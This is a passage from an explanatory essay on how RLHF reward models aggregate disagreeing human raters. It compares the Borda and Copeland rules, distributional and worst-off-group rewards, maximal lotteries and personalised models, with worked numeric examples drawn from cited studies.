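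A developer could instead weight raters by the taste itself, much as pollsters weight by past vote. The developer would need a population survey that measured the same taste, and matching raters to the population on their taste for length would not guarantee a match on anything else.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Weighting raters changes the electorate but not the voting rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that changing the electorate does not by itself fix a faulty rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found that when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot observe, ordinary reward training applies the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average share of the vote against the alternatives.

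Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put B ahead of A by 0.3, which predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, but only 40% do.

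*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting reward model ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so the two orders must match. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

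Borda favours compromise answers such as B, which no rater puts last, while 40% put A last. But B wins only because of the points it gets for ranking above C. Without C, A would get the higher reward. This matters for language models, which often produce several near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though someone must first decide how to measure similarity.

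Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, so it is more than routine data cleaning. A wins both of its contests, so it now gets the highest reward.

Neither rule accounts for how much raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants makes the answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor the answer that omits the grants. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

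Ratings could record strength of feeling, provided the developer does not remove it by dividing each rater's scores by that rater's slope.

### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer. An answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the raters love and half hate can have the same average reward, but the second has a larger variance. Random error also widens the distribution, so a developer should reduce that error before treating the variance as disagreement.

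They tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful, without telling the reward model which was which. With one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The figure fell to 53% when it trained on both, so the method had detected the hidden difference.

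The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted rewards did so on 13.4%, though it was two points less accurate on helpfulness. Scoring by the low end suits a choice between helpfulness and safety, but when raters differ in taste, it can let a small group come close to vetoing a reply.

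#### Contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary reward models separate the two answers about as widely on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. They also tested whether a narrow gap in reward could identify the disputed pairs. The table gives the probability that a strongly disputed pair looks more disputed than another pair, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
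|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained on wins and losses | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded preferences | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

The version trained on graded preferences predicted raters' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model. But about a third of the time, even the best detector would rank a disputed pair as less disputed than an undisputed one.

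Much of the later work is theoretical or uses simulated raters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. This can happen when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons. Later work extended this proof to more flexible reward models.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests a method for keeping preferences separate on 60 simulated raters, split equally into three groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. Because the researchers built these groups in, the simulation can test whether the method preserves them but not whether real raters form such groups.

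The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues used real people but trained no reward model. Answers A, B and C each had majority support on between 73 and 80 of the 107 prompts. When the researchers kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt, small differences in support looked large, because A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14.

### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

If raters fall into groups, a developer can fit a separate reward for each group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a 2024 method that estimates the groups and their rewards with the EM algorithm, then trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose the fitted rewards are as follows.

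| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Weighted average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Long | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 1 |

The average selects the short answer, while the worst-off rule selects the medium one. The worst-off rule would select the same answer if the minority were 1% of the population, so it protects small groups but also gives them great influence.

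The rule also needs a common zero for the groups' rewards, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Adding 10 to all of the minority's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it can change the answer the rule picks. The minority's rewards become 10, 15 and 20, so the majority is worse off than the minority on the medium and long answers but not on the short one, and the worst-off rule picks the short answer. A developer could set each group's zero at the reward for the starting model's usual answer, but that is a decision about fairness that cannot be derived from the data.

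Finding the groups requires more than one choice from each rater. If every rater chooses A or B once and the result is 50–50, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each answer. Asking the same raters again would help tell these cases apart. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, while one is not.

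With separate rewards, the developer can also train separate models or adapt one model to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives an example in which 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats. Personalisation could serve both groups, provided the system learns which kind of user it is talking to.

### Choosing a rule openly

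*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions. It uses an example with 23 voters to show why the choice matters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
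| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, picks A. The majorities form a cycle: most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and picks B.

A maximal lottery handles a cycle by choosing an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture beats it on average. Here it would choose A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so a minority doesn't get a proportional share. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, though their frequency in practice depends on how much people's rankings vary.

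Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to make the rule explicit. A jury could rank the same answers, and a stated voting rule would combine their rankings before reward training. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict raters' scores from their characteristics, then simulate and combine scores for a representative population. The second proposal extends post-stratification to individual answers, so it has the same problem with differences within groups.

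The rule also affects whether raters gain by exaggerating. Suppose two raters score an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0 instead, the third rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. The median is 6 either way, so the third rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Conitzer and colleagues also question whether developers should correct for raters' psychological quirks. They ask whether the "true" values behind a correction exist, and whether someone could misuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

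### When the model must give one answer

Each option has drawbacks, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes parts of the work on worst-off rewards, personalisation and maximal lotteries as not yet settled practice.

| Option | What users get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, weighted by population | A broadly acceptable answer | The winner depends on which other answers raters compared |
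| Majority label for each pair | The majority's answer | Minority votes on a pair have no effect |
| Low end of the reward distribution | An answer few people strongly dislike | Bland answers, and a near-veto for small groups |
| Worst-off group | An answer that each group can tolerate | Group size is irrelevant, and the zero is arbitrary |
| Maximal lottery | A random answer when majorities form a cycle | The same question can get different answers |
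| Separate models | The answer their own group prefers | The developer must identify each user's group |

Separate models can also divide people unnecessarily. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several systems with different goals might conflict.

A model can sometimes avoid choosing one view by presenting several or asking what the user wants, but automated evaluation may discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings of an unclear prompt, and 6.9 to replies that asked for clarification.

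Neither approach resolves a dispute over whether to help with a risky request at all. Among the 50 prompts that Zhang and colleagues' reward model rated most divisive in a public benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. In all 21 cases, the benchmark's AI judge preferred the reply that complied.
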